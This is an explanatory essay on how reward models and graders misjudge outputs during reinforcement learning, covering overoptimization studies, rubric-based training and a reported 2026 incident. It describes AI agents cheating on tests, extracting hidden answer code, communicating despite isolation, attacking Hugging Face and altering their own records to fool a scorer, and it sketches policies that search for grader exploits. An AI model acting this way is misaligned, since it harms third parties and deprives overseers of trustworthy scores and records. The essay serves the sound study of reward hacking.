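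On this view, systematic mistakes are dangerous even when each is small. The commenter's examples include consistent misclassification, a biased selection of diamonds, and software that freezes for a few minutes. The calculation for unpredictable errors suggests that the freeze doesn't belong on this list. If it happens at random and gives every output the same score, it doesn't affect the average update. It would matter if the AI could cause the freeze or tell when it was happening.

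Turner answered that even if all this were true, it wouldn't follow that a more robust reward function is the natural remedy, because developers might build one and still fail. More importantly, he argued that even if developers had to reward the AI very carefully in every diamond-related situation it actually experiences, until it is smart enough to steer its own training, this would still be "extremely different" from a guarantee that covers every counterfactual situation.

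By this point the two were closer than they sounded. The commenter had asked for correct scores on inputs that actually occur, and Turner had granted, for the sake of argument, that developers might need them. The commenter also conceded that he had little hope of picking out the right concept with one intervention at the start, and he expected to need continuing human feedback and an AI that wants to receive it. The two still disagreed about how far an AI's values would drift if some scores on real inputs were systematically wrong, and neither proposed an experiment that could settle the question.

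Turner's own example of successful training doesn't settle the question either. *A shot at the diamond-alignment problem* describes how developers might train an AI to acquire and produce lots of diamonds using only basic reward signals and extra reward data. If the AI makes the diamonds, the story counts as a success even if the AI also kills everyone. Turner pointed out that none of the failures he considers there depend on robust grading of unfamiliar inputs, but the commenter was not persuaded.

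### Scores given late in training

Turner suggests that the grader's scores probably don't matter in some late-training situations, or in any deployment situation. A superintelligent AI could secretly set its own learning rate to zero if it didn't want to change, or choose the scores itself if it did. He considers this suggestive but not conclusive evidence that developers should concentrate on early and middle training, when supervision is also easier.

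This depends on the AI having control over its own updates. For an ordinary policy, which has no such control, late scores can matter more than early ones. In the summary example with exact gradients, no shared features and no KL penalty, flattering summaries take over at around T = 600,000. If developers score these summaries correctly until T = 1,000 and then reintroduce the error, they only delay the takeover until roughly T = 900,000. If they instead make the error at first and correct it at T = 1,000, the takeover never happens. The early scores make little difference because flattering summaries are still too rare to affect the policy much.

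Turner cares about early training because values formed early might shape everything the AI learns later, a reason the example leaves out. If he is right, an early mistake could be permanent. He acknowledges that an AI whose bad values have settled may be able to avoid updates that would remove them. Scores given late in training could therefore become irrelevant whether the AI's values are good or bad, and developers would need to know which they are before they stopped worrying about the grader.

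### Correct scores and the wrong lesson

All four standards are about the accuracy of scores, but a policy can learn the wrong thing from accurate ones. In the gold-coin example, the trainer's rewards fit "touch a gold coin" and "touch any metal disc" equally well if every disc in the training mazes is gold. Shah gives a similar case, in which the AI thinks "this will make pretty, transparent rocks", produces real diamonds and is correctly rewarded, but might later fill the universe with clear quartz. A reader of Turner's diamond story worried that the AI would learn to stay near diamonds and never think of making any. Turner replied that developers could add diamond-making to the training tasks, though he expected the AI to think of it without them.

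Turner gives an example in which penalising forbidden behaviour makes a good AI worse. Developers search for situations in which the AI would leave the laboratory without permission, and penalise it whenever it does. In one, the AI believes that someone outside is dying and that asking for permission would take too long. It leaves to help, and the penalty makes it less likely to help people in future. The score was correct by the developers' rule, but it weakened a motive they would have wanted to keep.

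Incorrect scores can also help a policy learn the intended behaviour. A trainer who wants a dog to stand on its hind legs may start by giving it a treat for lifting its front paws slightly, even though that isn't the final goal. This example and the beneficial errors that Shang and colleagues found are exceptions to Byrnes's suggestion that replacing an exactly correct reward function with one that sometimes misjudges behaviour would seem only to make things worse.

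Byrnes distinguishes between rewarding an AI for doing the wrong thing and rewarding it for doing the right thing for the wrong reasons. More accurate scores can prevent the first mistake, but scores that depend only on what the AI does can't prevent the second. In *“The Era of Experience” has an unsolved technical alignment problem* (2025), he applies this distinction to a proposal for reward functions that adapt to user feedback, and argues that the proposal won't work.

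*Reward Function Design* (2025) describes a further complication for agents that plan. Many such agents have an actor, which chooses what to do, and a critic (or value function), which learns to predict future reward. The agent uses the critic to judge a plan before carrying it out, because the reward function can only score the plan afterward. Training makes the critic and the reward function agree on familiar situations, but they disagree on unfamiliar ones, and an inventive plan is likely to be unfamiliar. The limits of the critic's experience therefore matter as much as those of the grader's data. Even if the reward function were right about every input that training visited, the agent could still choose a terrible plan because its critic overestimated it.

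It is also unclear whether correct scores on every visited input would stop a model from cheating. In a post on reward hacking, Byrnes, writing as steve2152, notes that people often imply that models lie and look for loopholes because their training rewarded successful cheating. If so, a model whose training gave it no opportunity to cheat successfully would not lie or look for loopholes. Byrnes thinks this might or might not be true, and wants people to state it openly as a hypothesis.

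David Lindner, a safety researcher, described to Filan (2025) a training method that demands less of the grader. Later outcomes don't feed back into the reward for earlier steps. A human or another overseer judges in advance whether each step belongs to a good long-term plan, and rewards only plans that humans understand. The overseer doesn't have to decide whether an incomprehensible plan is brilliant or a trick, because neither earns a reward. In the summary example, an overseer who couldn't follow the unfamiliar format would keep scoring it too low, and the policy would never learn to write the best of the six summaries. The method also doesn't stop an overseer from wrongly approving a plan they understand, such as a flattering summary whose invented details look plausible.

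## Allowing for exploration and longer training

The outputs a policy can reach change during training, even if the model stays the same size. Drawing more samples, raising the temperature, rewarding novelty, training for longer and giving credit for partial progress can all let it reach rarer outputs. A grading error that is harmless in a short run may therefore become harmful in a longer one.

### An output that takes six unlikely steps

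*Inverse Reinforcement Learning Meets Large Language Model Post-Training* (Sun and van der Schaar, 2025) describes reinforcement learning as discovering successful actions and then repeating them. How hard they are to discover depends on when the rewards arrive. Suppose a coding agent can pass a faulty test suite with a trick that takes six unlikely steps in a row, each with probability 1/100. The whole trick has probability (1/100)⁶ = 10⁻¹², so if the grader rewards only the finished trick, the agent needs about 10¹² samples to produce it once.

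Now suppose the grader also rewards each step. The agent takes the first step after about 100 samples, and the updates make that step almost certain. It then needs about 100 more samples to find each later step, so it completes the trick after about 600 in total.

| How the agent searches | Samples needed, on average |
|---|---|
| Reward for the finished trick only | 10¹² |
| The same, at temperature 1.5 | 130 million |
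| The same, at temperature 2 | 1.7 million |
| Reward after every second step | 30,000 |
| Reward after every step, but the agent then takes each rewarded step only half the time | 6,300 |
| Reward after every step, with each step learned fully before the next | 600 |

The temperature figures assume that the agent has only one alternative at each step. A real model has thousands, and a high temperature also makes the nonsensical ones more likely.

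For comparison, Yue, Chen and colleagues trained on batches of 128 prompts with eight responses each (*Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, 2025). A run of a thousand such batches would contain about a million samples. If the trick were equally likely on every prompt and the grader gave no partial rewards, the chance of sampling it at least once during the run would be about one in a million at temperature 1 and about 45% at temperature 2.

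Developers can easily underestimate the range of outputs the grader will have to score if they inspect the policy under different sampling settings from those used in training. Yue and colleagues sampled at temperature 1 in these training runs but tested their models at temperature 0.6 with top-p 0.95. Under the test settings, a step with a 1% probability would never be sampled if a single alternative had the other 99%. If the first step of the trick had that probability, the grader would have to score it in about one of every hundred training samples, but the developers would never see it in a test.

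When the grader gives no partial rewards, training may not even begin to move towards a rare output. Cai, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, show this for GRPO, a widely used policy-gradient algorithm. GRPO draws a group of outputs for each prompt and gives output i the advantage

Aᵢ = (rᵢ − r̄) / (σ + ε)

where r̄ is the group's average score, σ is the standard deviation of its scores, and ε is a tiny constant that prevents division by zero. If every output in the group fails and scores 0, every advantage is 0, so the prompt contributes nothing to the update.

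The same formula can give a small grading error a large effect. If fifteen outputs in a group of sixteen have the same score and the sixteenth scores higher, it gets an advantage of √15, or about 3.9, whether it leads by 0.01 or 0.8.

A grader's mistakes can create partial rewards that nobody designed. If each extra compliment slightly raises a summary's score, a policy can gradually learn to write absurd flattery that the base policy would never write. The gibberish in the summary example can't be learned this way, because only the complete string scores well. Developers estimating whether a policy can reach a misgraded output should therefore check how the grader scores partial versions of it.

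Some methods reward exploration directly, such as the curiosity-driven methods that Sun and van der Schaar list for video games with rare rewards. These methods typically add a bonus for situations that are new to the agent, which are often new to the grader too. In the summary example, a bonus of more than 0.24 would raise the unfamiliar format's score above the base policy's average, so training would make the format more common instead of rarer. The same bonus would also raise the flattering summary's score if the policy had rarely written one. It could not make the gibberish more common, because the policy never produces it.

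Longer training adds samples and gives the policy time to move further from the base policy. A KL penalty limits this movement only while the reference policy stays fixed. ProRL, a 2025 recipe for long training runs, uses a KL penalty but periodically resets the reference policy, as Wu and colleagues describe. If each reset makes the current policy the new reference, and training reaches the penalised optimum each time, two stages at β = 0.1 are equivalent to one stage at β = 0.05, and five stages to one at β = 0.02. In the summary example, the share of flattering summaries would rise from 2% after one stage to 60% after five, with β still at 0.1.

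### How true reward rises and then falls

In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) measured how true reward changes as a policy moves away from the base policy. Because human labels were too expensive, they used a reward model with 6 billion parameters to define the true reward. They trained smaller reward models on 90,000 of this model's comparisons between pairs of policy outputs. They then optimized a policy with 1.2 billion parameters against each smaller model.

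The smaller model's score kept rising, but the true reward rose and then fell. If d is the square root of the KL divergence from the base policy, the true reward followed these formulas closely:

best-of-n: R(d) = d(α − βd)

reinforcement learning: R(d) = d(α − β ln d)

Here R is the gain over the base policy, and α and β are constants fitted to the data. This β is unrelated to the strength of the KL penalty. Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-n formula using results for n up to 1,000, and it then correctly predicted the results for n up to 60,000.

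The formulas also imply when the gains disappear. For best-of-n, the true reward peaks at d = α/2β and returns to its starting level at twice that distance, while for reinforcement learning it returns at about 2.7 times the peak distance. Without a KL penalty, the divergence grew roughly with the square of the number of training steps, so d grew roughly in proportion to the steps. If the formula held that far, a reinforcement learning run that reached its best true reward after 1,000 steps would be no better than the base policy after about 2,700.

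The grader's training examples came from the policy before optimization, so they covered the policy's outputs well at the start. Gao and colleagues expect that the decline happened mainly because the outputs moved away from those examples. For instance, longer answers might always be better in the training data but stop being better beyond a certain length. The evidence is indirect, but they do rule out one simpler explanation. If the true reward and the grader's errors were independent and normally distributed, a higher score would always mean a higher true reward on average, so this kind of random noise can't explain the decline.

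Adding a KL penalty didn't improve the true reward at any given divergence from the initial policy. It made the policy stop diverging sooner, much as ending the run early would, although Gao and colleagues caution that this result may depend on their training settings.

Gao and colleagues also compared the 1.2-billion-parameter policy with a 6-billion-parameter one. The larger policy started with a higher true reward and gained less from training. The true reward peaked at almost the same divergence for both, and the gap between the grader's score and the true reward was also nearly the same, although they had thought the larger policy might overoptimize sooner. The comparison covers only two sizes of GPT-3-era model, so it is weak evidence about current ones. The finding that true reward rises and then falls has more support. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026) notes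 that later work found the same pattern in methods that train on preferences without a separate reward model.

### Training against a fixed rubric

A more recent experiment found the same pattern with a language model as the grader. *Rubric Dropout* (Yang, Guo et al., 2026) trained Qwen3 models to answer medical and science questions. Each question came with a rubric, a list of weighted criteria such as "well-organized". GPT-4o mini judged which criteria an answer met, and the reward was those criteria's share of the total weight. Every 20 training steps, the policy answered questions from outside the training set. Both GPT-4o mini and Claude Sonnet 4.6, a stronger model that costs about 20 times as much, graded these answers.

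For the 8-billion-parameter model on medical questions, the scores from both judges rose until about step 240, when the stronger judge's score peaked at 31.2%. By step 600, the training judge's score had risen to 72%, while the stronger judge's had fallen. The gap between the two scores grew from 29 points to as much as 44. On science questions, the score from the stronger judge fell from 67.5% to about 46%.

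Yang and colleagues then tried a simple fix. At each training step, they dropped a random share of each rubric's criteria and computed the reward from the rest, using the same remaining criteria for all answers to a question. The table shows the stronger judge's scores in percent.

| Questions | Model size | Peak, full rubric | Steps 400–600, full rubric | Steps 400–600, 30% dropped | Steps 400–600, 50% dropped |
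|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Medical | 1.7 billion | 19.8 | 16.3 | 18.0 | 16.3 |
| Medical | 4 billion | 27.9 | 23.2 | 23.9 | 26.2 |
| Medical | 8 billion | 31.2 | 28.2 | 29.2 | 30.1 |
| Science | 1.7 billion | 50.3 | 34.4 | 36.8 | 37.8 |
| Science | 4 billion | 63.2 | 41.6 | 47.0 | 43.7 |
| Science | 8 billion | 67.5 | 50.4 | 56.8 | 57.4 |

With the full rubric, every model declined after its peak. The 4-billion-parameter model lost the most on both sets of questions, so the decline didn't consistently grow or shrink with model size.

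The stronger judge can make mistakes too. A constant bias would shift its whole curve but couldn't make it fall while the other judge's curve rose. A bias that changed along with the policy could cause this, so Yang and colleagues also looked at the answers. Late in training with the full rubric, the answers were largely repeated headings and placeholder lists, and every science answer ran to the length limit.

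The 8-billion-parameter model trained with half the criteria dropped produced fewer answers that the training judge overrated, although dropping criteria doesn't correct the judge itself. At step 600, the training judge, GPT-4o mini, passed about 89% of the criteria on science questions for the model trained with the full rubric and 88% for the one trained with half the criteria dropped. The share of criteria that it passed and the stronger judge rejected was 43% for the full-rubric model and 35% for the other.

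One possible reason is that random dropping makes narrow tricks less reliable. Suppose one answer leads the others because of a single criterion worth six points, and another leads because of six criteria worth one point each. If each criterion has an independent 50% chance of being dropped, both answers keep a lead of three points on average, but the first loses its whole lead half the time and the second only one time in 64. Yang and colleagues offer this as an intuition, not an established mechanism.

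The fix slowed the decline but did not stop it. With half the criteria dropped, the 8-billion-parameter model's score on science questions still fell 16.4 points from its peak, compared with 21.5 with the full rubric. Dropping similarly worded criteria together raised the late scores by another 0.8 to 2.8 points, because no near-copy of a dropped criterion was left to reward the same exploit. Dropping 60% of the criteria at random was worse than dropping none in the one setting where the researchers tried it. Most of these comparisons use one run per condition, so the smaller differences may be noise.

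### Whether training goes beyond the base policy

The experiments with reward models and rubrics show that training can lead a policy to produce outputs that its grader overrates, but not whether the base policy could already produce them. Researchers have debated a similar question for mathematics and code, where a program can check each answer. They usually measure pass@k, the share of problems for which at least one of k sampled answers is correct.

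Yue and colleagues found that trained models did better than their base models with one attempt per problem but worse with many. On one set of mathematics problems, a 32-billion-parameter base model solved about 9% more of the problems than its trained version when both had 128 attempts. The researchers concluded that training makes the policy better at finding solutions the base policy could already produce, but doesn't add new ones. If so, developers could preview most of the outputs the grader will have to score by sampling the base policy a few hundred times per prompt.

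They also found that the trained model's answers had low perplexity under the base model, meaning a high average log-probability per token. This evidence came from only two problems, and it is weaker because a long answer can have low perplexity even if a few of its steps are very unlikely. For example, six tokens with probability 1/100 raise the perplexity of a 1,000-token answer by only about 3%, compared with the same answer in which those tokens are certain. But the base policy would produce all six only once in 10¹² attempts.

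*ProRL* reported that prolonged training expands what a model can solve, and *AuXSpec* (2026) summarises the finding as an expansion that is largest where the starting model is weak. Wu and colleagues, four of whom also worked on ProRL, tested its models with thousands of attempts on most problems. The second version solved 48 questions that its base model never solved, but failed on 175 that the base model did solve. Some of these differences may come from chance or from checking errors. A checker that wrongly accepts one incorrect answer in a thousand would almost certainly count a question as solved after 8,192 attempts, even if all of them were wrong.

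Several studies from 2026 support the view that training mostly stays within the base policy's reach:

- *What Does an LLM Learn from Reinforcement Learning?* (2026) examined 29 school mathematics problems that a small model got right only after training. The base model solved every one of them within 64 samples.
- Yang (2026), in *What Outcome RL Buys*, compared 20 trained models with their starting models and found that the trained ones rarely solved problems the starting models had failed eight times. The gains came mostly from finishing within the length limit and from answering more reliably.
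- *Select and Improve* (2026) first taught models to reason only forwards or only backwards. Reinforcement learning didn't lead them to discover the missing strategy.

Other papers found that training clearly expanded the set of problems a model could solve. *AuXSpec* trained a 27-billion-parameter model to write formal specifications for programs. With up to 256 samples per problem, the trained model solved 33 problems that its starting model did not, and missed one that the starting model solved. In a controlled experiment, *How New Reasoning Strategies Emerge in RL Post-Training* (2026) found that the trained model reliably solved, within 16 attempts, hard problems that the base model practically never solved in 1,024. The result may also depend on the starting model. In *RL Excursions during Pre-Training* (2026), reinforcement learning increased the share of problems solved within 32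 attempts when it began directly from a pretrained model, but not when the model had first learned from worked examples.

These results conflict less than they seem to, because "beyond the base policy" always means absent from some number of its samples. An answer with a probability of 1 in 10,000 is missing from 256 samples about 97% of the time, but training can make it common after it is sampled once. Someone checking a grader can reasonably use a few hundred samples per prompt to preview a short run, but they are a poor guide to a long run with partial rewards.

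Training on a few solutions from a stronger model can make earlier samples a much worse preview of what the policy will produce. Cai and colleagues drew 256 samples per problem to find the limit of what a model could solve, then trained it on a stronger model's solutions to about 20 problems near that limit before continuing with reinforcement learning. After three rounds, the share of problems solved within 256 attempts was on average 9.8 points above the base models', whereas ordinary reinforcement learning lowered it by 0.5 points. Developers who add such examples should sample the policy again afterwards.

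Even without outside help, a trained policy may differ from its base policy at only a few points in each answer. *What RL Brings to Reasoning* (2026) generated text from a base model but used the trained model's top token wherever the two models' top choices differed. This changed about 4% of tokens and recovered 90.5% of the improvement from training. A misgraded output could likewise differ from ordinary text by only a few token choices.

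These studies all count correct answers, but a developer checking a grader needs to know about wrong answers that score well. The training update depends only on the score, so similar limits on discovery should apply to both kinds of answer. High-scoring wrong answers may still be easier to discover, since one like "Solution" is much shorter than a proof.

### Outputs that the policy stops producing

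Training can also move outputs out of reach. In one of Yue and colleagues' runs, accuracy on the training problems rose from 26.1% to 42.5%, while the share of problems solved within 256 attempts fell. Raising the trained model's temperature until its outputs were as varied as the base model's didn't restore the lost solutions. A small KL penalty didn't preserve them either. It left single-attempt accuracy about the same but sharply reduced the share of problems solved within 128 attempts.

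Wu and colleagues followed another model through 300 training steps on a set of olympiad problems. At step 30, it had gained 13 problems and lost 22 compared with the base model. By step 300, it had gained 5 and lost 61. On two other sets, the model had a net gain partway through training but a net loss by the end.

When a policy stops producing an output, the grader's errors on that output stop affecting training, and developers stop seeing them. In the summary example, the underrated format falls from one in 100,000 samples before training to about one in five million at the penalised optimum with β = 0.1. By contrast, once the policy samples an overrated output, training tends to make it more common, so developers have more chances to notice it.

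A planning agent's own errors can go undetected in the same way. An agent that overestimates a plan will try it, receive a low reward and correct the estimate, but an agent that underestimates a plan never tries it and so never discovers the mistake. A chess program that learns early to protect its queen can still discover that sacrificing the queen sometimes wins, but only if it keeps trying such sacrifices. Exploration is also no remedy when a single attempt does irreversible damage, for example if the agent disables its own training.

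Avoidance is sometimes desirable, as with the corrupting situations that Turner wants an AI to stay away from, but it offers protection only while it lasts. If developers later raise the temperature, add a novelty bonus or train the policy on new prompts, they may expose a grading error that they have no record of.

Training for longer can have the same effect. In the version of the summary example without a KL penalty, flattery falls to a low of about 1 in 50,000 summaries before eventually taking over. A developer who checked 10,000 summaries at that low point would have about an 80% chance of finding no flattery, and might conclude that training had removed the problem.

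## Allowing for more capable policies

Developers who have a working grader may keep it when they move to a stronger model. Even with the same prompts and the same number of samples, the new policy will produce a different range of outputs. Suppose a stronger policy takes over the summary task with these base probabilities:

| Summary | Weaker policy | Stronger policy |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Adequate | 0.899 | 0.399 |
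| 2. Excellent | 0.1 | 0.55 |
| 3. Long and flattering | 10⁻³ | 10⁻³ |
| 4. Excellent, unfamiliar format | 10⁻⁵ | 0.01 |
| 5. High-scoring gibberish | 10⁻³⁰ | 10⁻³⁰ |
| 6. Expert-written | 10⁻¹² | 0.04 |

A million samples now include about 40,000 expert-written summaries, so the labels developers bought for these have become useful. The samples also include about 10,000 summaries in the unfamiliar format, up from ten. The grader hasn't changed, but its average error rises from about 0.0008 to 0.0078, and nearly all of the increase comes from this format.

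The overestimate of flattering summaries does less harm than before. At the penalised optimum with β = 0.02, flattering summaries make up 20% of the stronger policy's outputs, compared with 60% of the weaker policy's, because they compete with more good summaries. The error would do more harm than before only if flattering summaries also became about six times as common.

The underestimate matters much more for a more capable policy. Once developers have corrected the flattering summary's score, also correcting the unfamiliar format's score raises the average true reward at β = 0.02 from 0.90 to 0.97. For the weaker policy, the gain was less than 0.002. A grader trained on weaker models' outputs can hold back a stronger model by giving low scores to good work unlike anything in the grader's training data.

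### Longer tasks, more tools and guesses about the grader

A stronger policy may also produce kinds of output that nobody thought to include in the table. If a stronger agent took each step of the earlier six-step trick for passing a faulty test suite with probability 1/10 instead of 1/100, it would complete the whole trick with probability one in a million. Even without partial rewards, the chance of the trick appearing in a run of a million samples would then rise from about 0.0001% to 63%.

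Long tasks are even more sensitive. The table shows the chance of completing a task in which every step has to succeed, assuming the steps are independent and the agent can't recover from a mistake.

| Steps in the task | 90% success per step | 99% success per step | 99.9% success per step |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 35% | 90% | 99% |
| 100 | 1 in 38,000 | 37% | 90% |
| 500 | about 1 in 10²³ | 1 in 150 | 61% |

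The same arithmetic applies to an honest solution and to an elaborate way of fooling the grader. A developer who tested the grader on the 90% policy would almost never have seen the grader score a completed hundred-step attempt of either kind.

New tools let a policy do things it couldn't do before. A policy without web access has to write its own summary of a report, but one with a search tool could find a published summary and copy it. The copied text might closely resemble the grader's training examples and so get a high score. Developers who wanted to train the policy to summarise would still consider that score wrong. More labelled summaries wouldn't fix the error, because the grader receives only the text, not a record of how the policy obtained it.

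A stronger policy may also be able to work out what its grader rewards. A weak policy produces outputs that the grader overrates by chance, but a policy that has learned about reward models from its training text might guess that long, flattering answers score well. If it reasoned this way in 1% of its attempts and acted on the guess in half of those, then before any training on this grader, flattering summaries would already be at least five times as common as in the table. Its outputs would also correlate with the grader's errors from the start, so developers could no longer expect those errors to cancel out.

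### Larger networks and sudden drops in true reward

In *The Effects of Reward Misspecification*, Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt (2022) tested how an agent's capability affects reward hacking. They trained agents on nine proxy rewards in four simulated tasks and measured the true reward separately. Some proxies gave the right considerations the wrong weights, some measured something different from what the designers wanted, and some covered only part of a simulated road network.

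| Task | What the true reward measures | Proxies tested | True reward fell with network size | Fell suddenly |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Controlling cars in highway traffic | Short commutes, gentle acceleration | 4 | 3 | 3 |
| Setting COVID restrictions | Health, economic and political costs | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| Playing the Atari game Riverraid | Game performance, with smooth movement in one version | 2 | 0 | 0 |
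| Giving insulin to a diabetic patient | Total cost of treatment | 1 | 1 | 0 |

The main experiments varied the networks' parameter counts by a factor of 100 to 10,000, depending on the task. Other experiments varied the length of training, the precision of the agent's actions and the quality of its observations.

One of the sudden drops came from a task in which the agent controlled cars joining a highway. The designers wanted short commutes, but the proxy rewarded a high average speed. Smaller networks merged their cars into the traffic, which slowed the other cars slightly. Larger networks stopped their cars on the ramp. This raised the average speed because the far more numerous cars on the highway could keep moving, but the passengers on the ramp stayed stuck. The larger networks did not gain a new action, since every network could brake, but training led them to use braking differently.

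Such a change can be abrupt even if skill improves smoothly. Suppose merging always scores 10, while blocking the ramp scores 9 for a small network and 11 for a large one. Training that finds the highest-scoring behaviour will switch from merging to blocking at the size where blocking passes 10. Networks below that size would behave well in tests.

The other declines were less dramatic. Larger networks trained with a reward that ignored political costs imposed COVID restrictions earlier, before there were clear signs of infection. In the insulin task, larger networks lowered the patient's medical risk but used so much insulin that treatment cost more overall. In Riverraid, larger networks did not reduce the true reward, although longer training lowered it for one of the proxy rewards. Some agents used a simulator bug that halted the plane at the start of a level, which let them survive without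 shooting.

Comparing the proxy with the true reward would have given developers little warning. Pan and colleagues measured the correlation between the two over 30 runs of a policy, once in the first 1% of training and once when the policy's proxy reward was highest. The correlation was usually lower at the later point but still clearly positive, and it was negative in only one of the traffic settings.

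The proxies were formulas the researchers wrote, so missing training data can't explain these failures. The policy's size may not fully explain them either, because the critic that predicted future reward grew along with the policy. Gao and colleagues found little effect of policy size in their language-model experiment, but the larger of their two policies was only five times the size of the smaller.

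### Cheating on tests in 2026

Recent models have made it harder to say what a test score measures. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, estimates a model's time horizon, which is how long a skilled human takes to do tasks that the model completes half the time. When METR (2026) tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in June, the estimate depended mostly on how METR counted attempts in which the model cheated.

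| Treatment of cheating attempts | Estimated time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count as failures | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discard | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count as successes | Over 270 hours | Beyond the reliable range of the tasks |

The model's behaviour is the same in every row. Cheating here means exploiting bugs in the test environment or using strategies that the task forbids. In one case, the model extracted hidden source code that contained the expected answer. METR detected a higher rate of cheating than in any other public model it had tested with the same setup. It did not consider any of the three estimates robust. It also noted that prompts and task wording can affect the rate, so the result may not carry over to ordinary use.

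A more serious case followed in July, during an OpenAI cybersecurity evaluation. About 1,200 agents that were supposed to be isolated from one another found a way to communicate, and about 700 of them took part in an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) concluded that the agents seemed to attack primarily to learn how the test's scorer worked, rather than to steal answers.

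Many of the agents had tasks that were unintentionally impossible. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) reports that 198 of the 898 tasks had never been solved by any of the company's models, and that these made up 93% of the tasks the agents discussed with one another. Most agents already had an answer that the scorer would have accepted, but after reading public material about the test, they expected a further check on how they had obtained it. OpenAI's version had no such check, so this activity did not improve their scores.

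The agents in this incident acted on mistaken expectations of what the scorer would do, which suggests that a grader's actual errors are not the only concern. The real scores still determine the updates during training. But once a policy has learned to reason about graders, developers also have to consider what it will do when it misunderstands one.

OpenAI puts more weight than METR does on agents' attempts to look up solutions, which it describes as a primary driver of the incident. It agrees that reasoning about the scorer kept many agents going after they had an acceptable answer. The two explanations are compatible, since different agents could have joined for different reasons and the same agent could have had both.

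OpenAI found that complex cheating became more common during a training run that contributed to the main model involved in the incident, and that the rewards reinforced it. In one case, an agent that was supposed to recreate a software package obtained the original, submitted a copy and received a high reward. OpenAI says this reinforcement may have contributed to the incident. METR did not investigate how the behaviour in the incident arose in training or whether it was part of a broader pattern.

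The agents were able to carry out an attack on another company, although the evaluation's designers had not written a scoring rule for one. This is good evidence that a capable policy can reach actions nobody has graded. It isn't evidence that a reward model lacked training examples, because the scorer checked the submitted answer and used no model to judge how the agent got it. OpenAI has also disclosed cases in which two outside testing partners found its models going beyond the intended limits of a test, partly because the models had become more capable. These cases make the July incident seem less unusual, but even together with it they don't show how often such incidents happen.

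Model size alone did not determine what the agents could reach. The main model was comparable in scale to GPT-5.6 Sol, and the agents responsible for most of the activity used exceptionally large amounts of reasoning. After the incident, OpenAI found that the instructions and software it uses for ChatGPT could reduce the tendency to compromise infrastructure more than a hundredfold. Even that reduction may not put an action out of reach. If it lowered the chance from 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 100,000, a million runs would still include about ten cases.

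Communication also changes the calculation from earlier sections, which assumed independent samples. Suppose each of 1,200 agents has a 1 in 1,000 chance of discovering some exploit. If they work separately, an average of about one will find and use it. If they share discoveries, there is about a 70% chance that at least one agent finds it, and then all 1,200 can use it.

### Improving the grader along with the policy

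If stronger policies find more of a grader's errors, one response is to strengthen the grader at the same pace, so that the policy would never be able to exploit it. This proposal assumes that judging a plan is easier than coming up with one, so a grader could stay ahead without being more capable than the policy.

A person can usually check an honest plan faster than they could have invented it, but Turner doubts that this holds when the plan is designed to mislead them by someone who knows how they judge plans. He suspects that a grader with human-level ability could not withstand an equally able agent whose only aim was a high score, and he sees no reason for this to change as both improve. Turner argues that giving the lowest possible score to any plan that looks suspicious would not help, because it amounts to scoring every possible plan adequately, which developers already couldn't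 do.

Turner also argues in *Inner and outer alignment decompose one hard problem* that the arrangement is wasteful, because part of the system would look for ways to trick the grader while another part tried to prevent this. He quotes a comparison with a toaster that has a heating element to warm the bread and a tiny refrigerator to cool it down.

How much a grader must improve depends on how its errors are distributed. With the independent, normally distributed errors of the earlier example, the average overestimate of the highest-scoring plan grows from about 0.49 for a million plans to about 0.71 for a trillion. Reducing the standard deviation of the errors from 0.1 to about 0.07 would bring the average overestimate back to 0.49, so making the grader's typical errors about a third smaller could offset a millionfold increase in the number of plans the policy searches.

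Rare, large errors are much harder to keep up with as policies become more capable. Suppose the grader scores one plan in a billion far too high. A search through a million plans has about a 1 in 1,000 chance of including such a plan, while a search through a trillion would include about a thousand. Making the grader more accurate on ordinary plans wouldn't help. Turner's pessimism makes more sense if graders have errors of this kind, and Kwa, Zhao and their colleagues found isolated inputs that graders scored far too high.

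Turner's objection and his wider case against robust grading have less force for ordinary policy-gradient training, unless the policy itself learns to search for high scores. Shah's reply that a grader only has to withstand the particular agent it faces still holds in principle. The commenter who separated the two kinds of unfamiliar input similarly wanted a reward function far better than today's, though not necessarily a perfect one. He suspected that Turner's alternative would look more conventional once someone turned it into a specific design. Another reader worried that any such design would be a disguised reward function with the same weaknesses. None of them showed how developers could tell, before training the next policy, whether a grader was good enough for it.

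Developers can also improve a grader by showing it more of what the policy does. Since the July incident, OpenAI has been expanding its use of graders that assess both whether and how an agent completed a task. These graders reward an agent for recognising a broken task, asking for clarification or stopping safely. They could catch the copied software package or the copied summary, which look fine to a grader given only the result.

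Agents may try to control what a grader sees if it relies on records of their behaviour. In July, the agents METR studied expected the scorer to check their records, and METR found that at least 20% of the agents showed a clear interest in tampering with them. About 7% of the records contained altered entries, although all the alterations METR noticed were small. The agents' stated aim was always to fool the automated scorer, not people. A grader that relies on such records therefore needs ones that the agent can't change.

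Pan and colleagues raised the same problem for their own proposed safeguard, a detector that compares a new policy's actions with those of a trusted, usually smaller one. If developers train the policy to satisfy the detector, the detector has to withstand a policy that is learning to get past it. The detectors they tried weren't reliable even when no policy was trained against them. On a scale where guessing scores 50% and perfect detection 100%, each scored below 60% on at least one task.

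A stronger grader may also make a fall in detected cheating harder to interpret, because the grader could have stopped the cheating or the policy could have moved to outputs the grader still gets wrong. METR was somewhat reassured that GPT-5.6 Sol's bad behaviour was obvious enough for OpenAI to notice and report. If a future model showed much less of it, METR might become more concerned, because the model could have learned to avoid detection.

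### When the policy can search for itself

The high-scoring gibberish has been harmless so far because only a deliberate attack on the grader would find it. A policy that can run programs might be able to carry out the attack itself. Suppose it tries this in one of every 10,000 samples and succeeds in a tenth of those. It would then submit the gibberish with probability 10⁻⁵ instead of 10⁻³⁰, or about ten times in a million samples.

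Teacher forcing on only the prompt and the final text would not detect this change. The policy is still as unlikely as before to write the gibberish from scratch, but it can easily copy it once a search program has printed it. Developers would have to estimate the probability of the whole sequence of actions, including the decision to start the search.

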